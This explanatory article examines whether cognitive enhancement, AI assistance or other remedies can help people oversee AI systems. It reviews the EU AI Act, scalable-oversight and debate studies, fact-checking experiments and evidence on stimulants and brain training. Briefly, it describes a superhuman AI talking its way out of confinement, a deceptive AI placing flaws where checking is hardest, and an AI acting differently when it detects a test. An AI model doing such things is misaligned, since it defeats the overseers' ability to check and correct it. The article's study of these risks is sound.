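# Cognitive enhancement and human oversight of AI

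## What is cognitive enhancement, and why is it linked to overseeing AI?

Cognitive enhancement is an intervention in the body or brain that raises a healthy person's ability to learn, think, remember or perceive. Coffee is an everyday example. More ambitious methods include embryo selection, gene editing and electronic devices in the brain, though nobody has yet shown that these make a healthy person more intelligent.

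Cognitive enhancement is mainly a subject in medicine and ethics, but some people who study the risks of AI have also taken it up. AI systems increasingly do work that their users and developers find hard to check. If that continues, people may lose the ability to tell whether a system is doing what they want. Possible responses include developing better ways to check the work, such as using other AI systems, and improving the cognitive abilities of the people who check it.

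### Enhancement, therapy and tools

Definitions of cognitive enhancement vary in scope. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, define it as amplifying the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". Their definition includes schooling, e-mail and peer-reviewed journals.

The definition at the start of this section is narrower and excludes external tools. This distinction matters for oversight. A notebook, spreadsheet or chatbot can help someone check an AI system's work, but it leaves their brain unchanged, and a chatbot's help is only as good as the chatbot. Someone whose own memory or reasoning has improved can use that improvement in every task without having to trust another machine.

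Tools have had larger effects than biomedical methods so far. Bostrom and Roache put the typical gain from biomedical methods at 10–20% on some laboratory test, while memory tricks could improve performance on a narrow memorisation task by more than 1,000%. They still thought biomedical methods were worth pursuing because their effects are broad. A drug that improves working memory should help with everything that relies on it. That argument has weakened since 2009, because a general-purpose chatbot is also an external tool and can help with almost any written task.

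Therapy restores abilities that illness, injury or a disorder has reduced. The same drug can therefore be therapy for a patient with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and enhancement for a healthy student before an exam. An implant that lets a paralysed person type is therapy, even if similar hardware might one day enhance healthy people. Some cases are hard to classify, and Bostrom and Roache give the example of keeping full mental performance into old age. They also observed that every licensed drug with some enhancing effect had come to market as a treatment for a disease, and that researchers struggled to get funding for anything else. Evidence from patients is therefore often easier to find than evidence from healthy people, but a benefit in one group does not establish a benefit in the other.

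The main kinds of enhancement are:

- **Drugs and brain stimulation**, which alter the brain's chemistry or electrical activity, usually for a limited time, to improve attention, memory or learning.
- **Genetic methods**, which select or edit DNA, mostly in embryos or in the cells that become eggs and sperm, to make higher ability more likely in the resulting person.
- **Implants**, chiefly brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or do both.
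- **New senses**, which use a worn or implanted device to give the brain information that human sense organs do not pick up, such as the direction of magnetic north.

A BCI is similar to a tool because an outside computer does part of the work, but the definition covers it because the device acts directly on the brain. Mental training is also hard to classify. It changes the brain only through practice, though researchers often study it for the same effects as drugs and stimulation.

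### The IQ scale

Writers on enhancement usually state gains in IQ points. An IQ test compares a person's performance with that of a representative sample of people the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15 points. Scores roughly follow the bell-shaped normal curve, which gives an estimate of how rare a score is.

| Distance above average | IQ | Share of people at or above it | Expected number among 8 billion people |
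|---|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 130 | about 1 in 44 | about 180 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | about 1 in 32,000 | about 250,000 |
| +7 SD | 205 | about 1 in 780 billion | almost certainly none |

The bottom row is an arithmetic extrapolation beyond the people on whom the scale is based. Test makers have no population at +7 SD on which to calibrate a test, and the normal curve may not be accurate that far out. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby similarly noted in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) that surveys found few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200.

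Strong enhancement means a gain of at least about 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates research into it, describes the goal in *HIA and X-risk part 2* as a gain of 30 or 50 points, enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. A 30-point gain would bring an average person to 130, short of genius, at a level about one person in 44 reaches. But if everyone in a population gained 30 points and the distribution kept its shape, the share of people above 160 would rise about 700-fold. Even a 5-point gain would multiply that share by about four.

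An IQ score ranks a person within a population. It does not measure an amount of intelligence, so a person who scores 160 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 80. Benson-Tilsen counts wisdom, judgement, creativity, performance under stress and working well in a team as parts of intelligence, and accepts that IQ does not come close to measuring them all. He treats kindness and conscientiousness as separate from intelligence. He worries that traits are hard to increase if researchers cannot easily measure them, so enhancement would in practice aim at IQ. It would then miss several qualities that an overseer of AI needs.

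### What an overseer has to do

Human oversight is people's ability to understand what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include certain AI used in recruitment or to identify people remotely by their faces.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, obliges providers, broadly the organisations that develop the systems, to design them so that the people in charge of oversight can:

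- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

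To guard against individual error in remote biometric identification, the Act also generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Member states and the EU can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

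None of these duties applies yet. EU lawmakers set the date at 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records, but later postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The delay covers both providers and deployers. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that it gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards that compliance will be based on.

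The two articles assume that a trained person with a suitable interface can oversee an AI system. That is plausible for software that ranks job applications, but much less certain for a system whose work no available expert can follow, and neither article sets a procedure for that case. The Act's approach to automation bias is similarly optimistic. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, but an overseer who knows about the bias can still give in to it.

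Greater intelligence would help with some of these duties more than others. Interpreting an output or noticing a hidden flaw in a plan takes reasoning and knowledge, but overseers need authority and a working switch to halt a system, however intelligent they are.

### From intelligence amplifiers to enhanced people

Even before modern AI, people wanted to strengthen human intelligence because the world had become too complicated. Ashby wrote in 1956 that people had built a civilisation beyond their understanding and that it was getting out of hand. He did not expect exceptional individuals to rescue it, because human intelligence, like human muscle, has limits. He compared that hope to a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves. The real advance in physical power came when James Watt's steam engine let people draw on sources outside the body.

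Ashby's amplifier was a machine. He treated intelligence as the ability to select the right answer from many possible ones, and argued that selection can grow if it happens in two stages. Suppose a man decides which of two plumbers to call, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). Ashby suggested that people could similarly specify an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and a machine could search for an arrangement that met those conditions.

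AI researchers would now recognise a difficulty in this scheme. The machine would settle on any arrangement that met the stated conditions, even one its designers would hate for reasons they had not thought to list. The problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or humanity intend is now called alignment.

Ashby also formulated the law of requisite variety, which bears on oversight. According to *Intelligence Amplification*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, a controller needs "at least as much variety (range of possible responses)" as the system it regulates. People with few possible responses therefore cannot fully control a system that can do many things. More modest oversight is easier, because keeping a system within broad limits takes fewer responses than steering its every action.

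In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1963) wanted to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He named four means: physical tools, language, methods and training. One of his examples was an imaginary typewriter that could copy and rearrange text, much as word processors later did. He argued that easier redrafting would let a writer manage more complicated lines of thought, and that the benefit would spread to other work. His four means did not include drugs or surgery, so the early history of "intelligence amplification" is largely a history of external tools.

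In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described four routes to minds more intelligent than humans: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

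Vinge doubted that a superhuman machine could be kept confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years of their own time, he argued, they could surely devise "helpful advice" that led to their release. Enhancing human intelligence seemed easier to him than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

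Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also prove safer than building a machine from scratch, but he concluded that he could not say it would. Amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", he wrote. Humans evolved through deadly competition, and a machine without that background might turn out more benign. Vinge took enhancement as seriously as its later advocates did, but he doubted their common assumption that a human mind is the safer starting point.

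The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the biological routes more systematically in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The title refers to an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Bostrom considered genetic selection, brain-computer interfaces and several other paths alongside AI. He was sceptical about implants for healthy people. He thought biological enhancement could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, but expected machine intelligence to go much further eventually.

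In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made enhancement part of a plan for surviving AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for halting the development of superintelligence. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the book's website, invites biologists, investors and policymakers to help make people more intelligent. It argues that the alignment problem is probably too hard for today's researchers, but that smarter ones might solve it. It does not guarantee success and disclaims expertise in the biotechnology.

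Two proposals have come out of this history. One, which Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, is to make people smarter so that they can solve alignment. Some people would have to become much more capable, early enough to matter, and then work on safety. They would not have to keep pace with AI forever, because a solution would remain useful after AI had overtaken them.

The other proposal is to link people to AI so that they stay in control. Elon Musk, the founder of the implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have each suggested that humans may need to merge with AI to avoid being left behind. Merging means coupling a brain to AI so closely that the two work as one system. This proposal depends more on the connection than on the brain's own intelligence. The connection would have to remain useful as the AI improved, and the person would still have to be the one making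 the decisions.

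## What limits people who oversee AI, and how much can AI assistants help?

People who oversee AI face five main limits. A system may produce more than they can read, act faster than they can respond, or do work they cannot understand. Even when they have the time and knowledge to check the work, their attention may slip, or they may judge it badly and feel sure they are right.

Enhancing the overseers' brains is only one way to deal with these limits. An organisation could also employ more overseers, give them better tools or slow the AI down, for example by making it wait for approval. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each remedy would help.

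| Limit | Better brain | More staff | Better tools | Slower AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of output | A little, through faster reading | Yes, if someone can put the pieces together | Yes, if the filtering is reliable | Yes |
| Speed of action | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, for problems that designers foresee | Yes |
| Depth of understanding | Probably, up to a point | Only if they bring missing expertise | Sometimes | Only by giving people time to study |
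| Sustained attention | Perhaps | Yes, through shorter shifts | Yes, through alerts | Partly, though waiting is dull |
| Biased or overconfident judgement | Uncertain | Yes, if people judge independently | Some help and some do harm | Only if people use the time to check |

### Volume of output

The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. If each item were 100 words long, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 486 hours, or twelve 40-hour weeks, to read them all. Doubling the person's reading speed would still leave 243 hours of reading.

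To finish in one eight-hour day, a single reader would have to be about 61 times faster than normal. The work could also be split among 61 ordinary readers. Each would read about 1,150 items, and could miss a plan that only made sense when someone compared several readers' shares. An AI tool could pick out the messages that matter, but the readers would then depend on it to catch everything important. The organisation could also cap the number of messages that agents send, but the agents would get less done.

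Software developers already have a version of this problem, because AI helps their colleagues write more code for them to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found that nearly all of them had used AI for review, and 79% used it to understand a proposed change or to guide their review. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing the extra code. They are only correlations, however, and interviews suggested that developers with the most to review may be the ones who turn to AI.

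### Speed of action

An AI agent can delete a file or send a payment in less time than a person takes to read what it is about to do. Someone who thinks twice as fast would still be too late, and extra staff would help only if the agent had to wait for them. Designers can instead build in automatic limits, such as a spending cap, or make actions easy to reverse. These safeguards work for the problems the designers thought of.

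Requiring approval for every action solves the timing problem, but it delays everything the AI does, so users have a reason to stop requiring it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of how people use its coding agent. Experienced users were more likely to let the agent work without approving each step, and the longest sessions ran for more than forty minutes. Experienced users also interrupted more often during complex tasks. This is a sensible way to save effort if they notice when they need to step in.

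### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the number of responses a controller needs. Suppose that an agent can go wrong in 1,024 ways and its overseer has 16 possible responses. Suppose also that giving the same response to two different faults always leads to two different results. However well the overseer chooses, at least 64 different results remain possible, because:

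number of possible results ≥ number of faults ÷ number of responses

Subtracting 4 bits from 10 leaves the overseer with 6. Doubling the number of responses removes only one more bit. The overseer would need 1,024 responses, one for each fault, to guarantee one good result.

The law does not apply to a stop button in this way, because pressing it has much the same result, a halted system, whatever the fault, so one response can deal with thousands of faults. A stop button is less useful when halting is dangerous, as it could be for a system that runs a power grid, or when the harm has already happened.

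Having enough responses also does not guarantee control. An overseer with 1,024 options can only guess which to use without knowing which fault has occurred. Colleagues and software can also supply the extra responses, and engineers can reduce the number of possible faults by restricting the agent's permissions. The law is therefore a good argument for giving overseers more options, but a weak one for enhancing their cognition.

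### Is checking easier than producing?

If people could only oversee work they could have done themselves, they would lose control of any AI more capable than they are. Many researchers hope to avoid this because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could work out by hand which two prime numbers multiply to give 829,348,951, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check that 7,919 and 104,729 do.

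This advantage shrinks when the checker has to show that something is absent. Passing a few tests does not show that a program has no hidden flaw, because the flaw may appear only on inputs that nobody has tried. The advantage also shrinks when people disagree about what a correct answer would be, or when the results of a decision will take years to appear. A deceptive AI could also put a flaw where checking is hardest.

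Debate is one proposal for making hard work easier to check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so they can narrow a large dispute to a small step that the judge can follow. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the main theoretical result, which is that debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This holds even if the judge is limited to polynomial time, which roughly means that the judge has to work quickly. The proof assumes that the debaters never miss a good argument and that the judge makes no mistakes on the small steps, but people do make such mistakes.

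Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how success depends on the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it oversees. All the players in their experiments were language models. One model, the "Guard", acted as overseer, and another, the "Houdini", tried to defeat it. The researchers gave each model Elo ratings, like those of chess players, for how well it played each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

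p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when its rating in the game equals its opponent's, and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They proposed a relationship with three stages. Below a certain threshold of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that threshold, its rating rises with its ability. Once it has mastered the game, further ability adds nothing. If people follow the same pattern, enhancement would help an overseer only in the middle stage, where the work is neither too hard to do at all nor already easy.

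In the debate experiments, two models argued for three rounds and a third acted as judge. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference. On another set of questions, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference. The first result suggests that improving the judge could help, but the chance of successful oversight generally fell as the gap in general ability grew. At a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who guessed.

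That estimate comes from curves fitted to the experiments, and it allows for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. It does not mean human judges would do equally badly. Nobody knows how to convert a gap on a chatbot leaderboard into IQ points, so the study cannot show how much enhancement would be enough.

### Attention and overconfidence

People can miss faults even in short work that they can understand. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

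Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they may have spent some of the extra time fixing the code. Those who caught a defect also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which could mean they were reading or thinking.

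More skilled programmers caught more of the silent defects, but even advanced programmers missed many. Self-described beginners caught 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents had no clear effect, so knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool.

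Vigilance may fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a failure and then a correct task. These numbers are small too, and across all the tasks an earlier failure made no difference to the catch rate. If the effect is real, an organisation might keep reviewers alert by planting known faults in their work, though the experiment did not test this.

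Feedback may also help. After three tasks, participants saw how their code had performed. In the second round, the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence barely changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews research on the shortcuts people take when they judge AI output. Some treat fluent writing or a list of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Users also tend to prefer and trust AI models that flatter them. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) notes that oversight often becomes a procedure people follow without really examining the work.

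Greater intelligence may not prevent these errors, since a clever person can also be overconfident. Adding more people can help if each forms a view before they compare answers. But if they all see the same persuasive explanation from an AI, they may all make the same mistake.

### AI-assisted oversight

The main alternative to enhancement is AI-assisted oversight, in which other AI systems help people check an AI's work. An assistant can criticise an answer, look for evidence or break a large problem into smaller ones. It can also read far more than any person can. Organisations can use assistants now and replace them when better ones become available, whereas strong enhancement does not yet exist.

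*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that AI assistance with oversight works best when the person and the AI have different strengths. It warns that an assistant which "spoon-feeds" people a persuasive answer could lead them to defer to it every time, leaving little reason to involve them.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of assistance on a fact-checking task. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Skilled raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence by the share of runs that agreed with that verdict.

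In the first round, 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several people was right 80.6% of the time. The AI did better, at 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

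The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They gave nine groups of people different versions of an assistant and compared them with a group that had no help. Only one version significantly improved accuracy, to 73.3%. It showed people the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

Over-reliance explains much of the difference. On sentences the AI judged correctly, people who saw its verdict, reasoning and evidence were right about 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and reasoning did significantly worse than people without help, so there was no clear overall gain. Showing only the verdict and a confidence score also led people to accept the AI's mistakes.

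People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, slightly above the 61.5% of people without help. The researchers also tried a debate format, with two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which caused no over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. The debates involved a lot of reading, and people may have ignored them.

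In a further round, the researchers gave people the search results and quotations, took a majority vote on the uncertain sentences, and again used the AI's answers for the rest. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This is one of the better results for AI-assisted oversight, but it may be slightly inflated, because some participants had practised in earlier rounds and the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

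With practice, people from the same pool scored 82.7% without help in a later round, compared with 75.1% in the first. Showing them evidence no longer helped significantly, and an assistant that added its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An assistant that helps a beginner may therefore hold back someone more skilled. If enhancement ever produced better overseers, they might need different assistants, and the benefits of enhancement and assistance would not simply add together.

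### Newer studies and harder tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of problems, including expert questions, long documents and conversations in which people had to detect deception. More than 420 people recruited online took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the main test set, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time, and the two combined were right 69.3% of the time.

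The study was much too small to tell whether that gain of 0.4 percentage points was real. There was also little room for improvement, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks it was no better than chance, so the method that worked for fact-checking could not identify the cases that needed a person.

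Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI got right, and the gain on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant. Following good advice improves a person's score but does little to protect them from an AI that gives bad advice.

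None of the participants were chosen for their expertise, and specialists might have done better, particularly on the expert questions. People and the AI also made different kinds of mistakes. In one set of tasks, people were better at spotting attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. A better way of assigning cases to people or the AI could make more use of these different strengths.

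Legal work has produced a more positive result. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined reviews of court rulings against people who had not responded to a claim. Reviewers without help were less accurate than the AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked. Those who had its help accepted some of its mistakes but caught most, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

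Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants who were shown a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could make oversight worse when the overseer is already too confident.

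### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Over-reliance takes two forms. People may follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the AI did not point it out (an error of omission). Errors of omission are harder to guard against because there is no suspicious advice to question.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises some ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. Explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can make over-reliance worse. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps, but it takes more of their time, and saving time is usually the reason for using the AI.

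Using AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Someone who hands over routine work gets less practice, and may be less able to step in when the machine fails. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues carried out before their experiment, one regular AI user said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. *Trusting the Tool* also cites recent work in which people who received fluent help felt they understood a subject well but learned the least. A personal impression and a study of learning do not show how much skill experienced overseers lose, or how quickly. Still, organisations that rely on AI assistants would be wise to have staff do some of the work without them.

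Cognitively enhanced overseers might depend less on help from a second AI, which could miss the same problems as the first. But they could still get out of practice, and they would still need to learn the subject.

### What people still have to do themselves

AI assistants can take over a lot of reading and searching, and other AIs can check their work, but at some point a person has to decide how far to trust them and whether to accept an answer. Test results and track records make that decision easier, though they are less useful if the AI behaves differently when it detects a test.

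People also have to make sure that the assistant is answering the right question. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, the AI broke each problem into smaller parts for people to help with, but this did not improve the detection of deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. A person who worked carefully through every part would still not have checked for deception.

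Finally, people have to decide what they want from AI. Jain and colleagues argue that human values change and that an AI could not work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. Even if a sufficiently capable AI learned to predict their answers, someone would still need to check those predictions against what people actually say, especially on questions they have not yet had to consider.

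## Can drugs, training or brain stimulation make healthy adults learn and think better?

Drugs, mental exercises and stimulation through the skull do not require surgery, so if they worked well, the people who oversee AI today could use them. *Beyond attention* (2026) cites a global survey in which 14% of respondents had taken drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to improve their cognitive performance, up from 5% in 2015. The measured gains in healthy adults are small, and there is stronger evidence for ordinary schooling.

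### Stimulants

Most of the research concerns three prescription drugs. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and d-amphetamine for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. All three affect dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and attention, though modafinil does so only weakly.

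*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. It measured the effect of a single dose as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between average scores on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

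| Drug | Studies | Overall effect (95% confidence interval) | Abilities that clearly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating information in memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibiting a response (0.27) |
| d-Amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

Modafinil's overall effect fell within the range that Roberts and colleagues treated as negligible. D-amphetamine's average effect was as large as methylphenidate's, but the results varied so much that the true effect could be zero. The researchers concluded that d-amphetamine produces no improvement. Their data do not quite support this, because their test for a negligible effect was inconclusive.

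Methylphenidate's overall effect of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points on the IQ scale (0.21 × 15). This conversion is only illustrative, because the studies tested memory, attention and self-control, and a 3-point gain on those tests is not a 3-point gain in IQ. Most participants were in their twenties, and their scores probably varied less than the whole population's, which would make 3 points an overestimate. The benefit also probably ends when the drug wears off. Even a true 3-point gain would be about a tenth of what strong enhancement requires.

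The true effects may be smaller still, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked the necessary data, and many of those had found no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), covered 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine and also found small gains. *Enhancement stimulants* tested Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, in healthy people and found no effect on any of numerous measures of memory, creativity and other abilities. The study was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one.

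Students often take these drugs to pass exams. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 healthy students four short texts to study and an exam on them the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

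The title of that study overstates what a sample of 75 people can establish. A trial of this kind would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21. The results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

### Effort and judgement

Most laboratory tests are simpler than professional work, so *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task, the knapsack problem. Participants saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had four minutes to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 combinations, so people need a systematic approach to find the best one in that time.

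Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. Each took methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session, without knowing which was which. The order varied between participants. In every session, they attempted eight puzzles twice.

The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on a puzzle and made about six more moves (adding an item to the knapsack or removing one). The increase was also clear for d-amphetamine, but not for modafinil. Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value of their knapsacks fell slightly on the drugs.

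Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the average gain in value per move, and it fell on all three drugs. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because someone who makes more moves and ends up with the same value gains less per move. The first full knapsack people put together is better evidence. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests that people were choosing more randomly from the start.

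People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to rise above average. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* similarly reports that stimulants help most when a person's performance is low to begin with.

This is a problem for using stimulants to improve judgement. A reviewer looking for a hidden flaw in an AI's work cannot check everything, so they have to choose where to look. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who caught silent defects had taken longer, but a stimulant might make the search less systematic as well as longer, especially for the best reviewers. Bowman and colleagues tested only one kind of puzzle, with single doses at the high end of medical practice, so results could differ for other work or lower doses.

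Roberts and colleagues cite an earlier review which concluded that these drugs may lead people to overestimate how well they are performing. This is a concern for AI oversight because overseers are already prone to overconfidence.

Stimulants are easier to justify when the overseer is tired or the work is monotonous. *Multidisciplinary cognitive performance optimization for mission-critical decision makers* recommends that clinicians consider them in nearly every case, unless there is a medical reason not to, because they can be very effective against fatigue and for sustained attention. The pooled result for methylphenidate and sustained attention supports part of this. But methylphenidate raises blood pressure and can cause dependence, and an employer could shorten shifts instead.

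### Why brain training rarely raises general ability

Working memory is the ability to briefly hold and use information, as in mental arithmetic. People with better working memory tend to do better at other mental tasks, so researchers hoped that exercising it would raise general ability. A common exercise is the n-back task, in which a person sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item a set number of places earlier.

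People usually get better at whatever they practise, but the improvement has to carry over to other tasks to be useful. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* describes two kinds of transfer. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, such as a different test of working memory. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that have little in common with the training, such as those involving language. An overseer would need far transfer, because checking an AI's work is not much like a working-memory exercise such as n-back.

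*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons between trained and untrained groups. Training reliably improved performance on other working-memory tests, but it did not improve intelligence, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* that near transfer is more reliable than far transfer, and that limited transfer has long restricted the uses of working-memory training.

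Too little practice does not seem to explain the limited transfer. Fu and colleagues cite early research that linked more training to more transfer, but later meta-analyses found little or no link, or found one mainly for the tasks most similar to the training. In *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, school students improved at working memory but did not improve significantly in either of the two broad forms of intelligence that the researchers measured. Their scores rose on some individual tests and fell on others, so a study that used only one of those tests could have reported a gain or a loss in intelligence when neither had happened.

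*Unraveling the Link Between n‐Back Working Memory and Algebraic Ability in Adolescents* offers a possible reason. Students who did better at n-back also did better at algebra, but n-back training did not improve their algebra. Training may make people more efficient at the exercise without increasing the amount they can hold in mind. Someone who learns to remember digits in groups, for example, can recall a longer number but may be no better at following a long proof.

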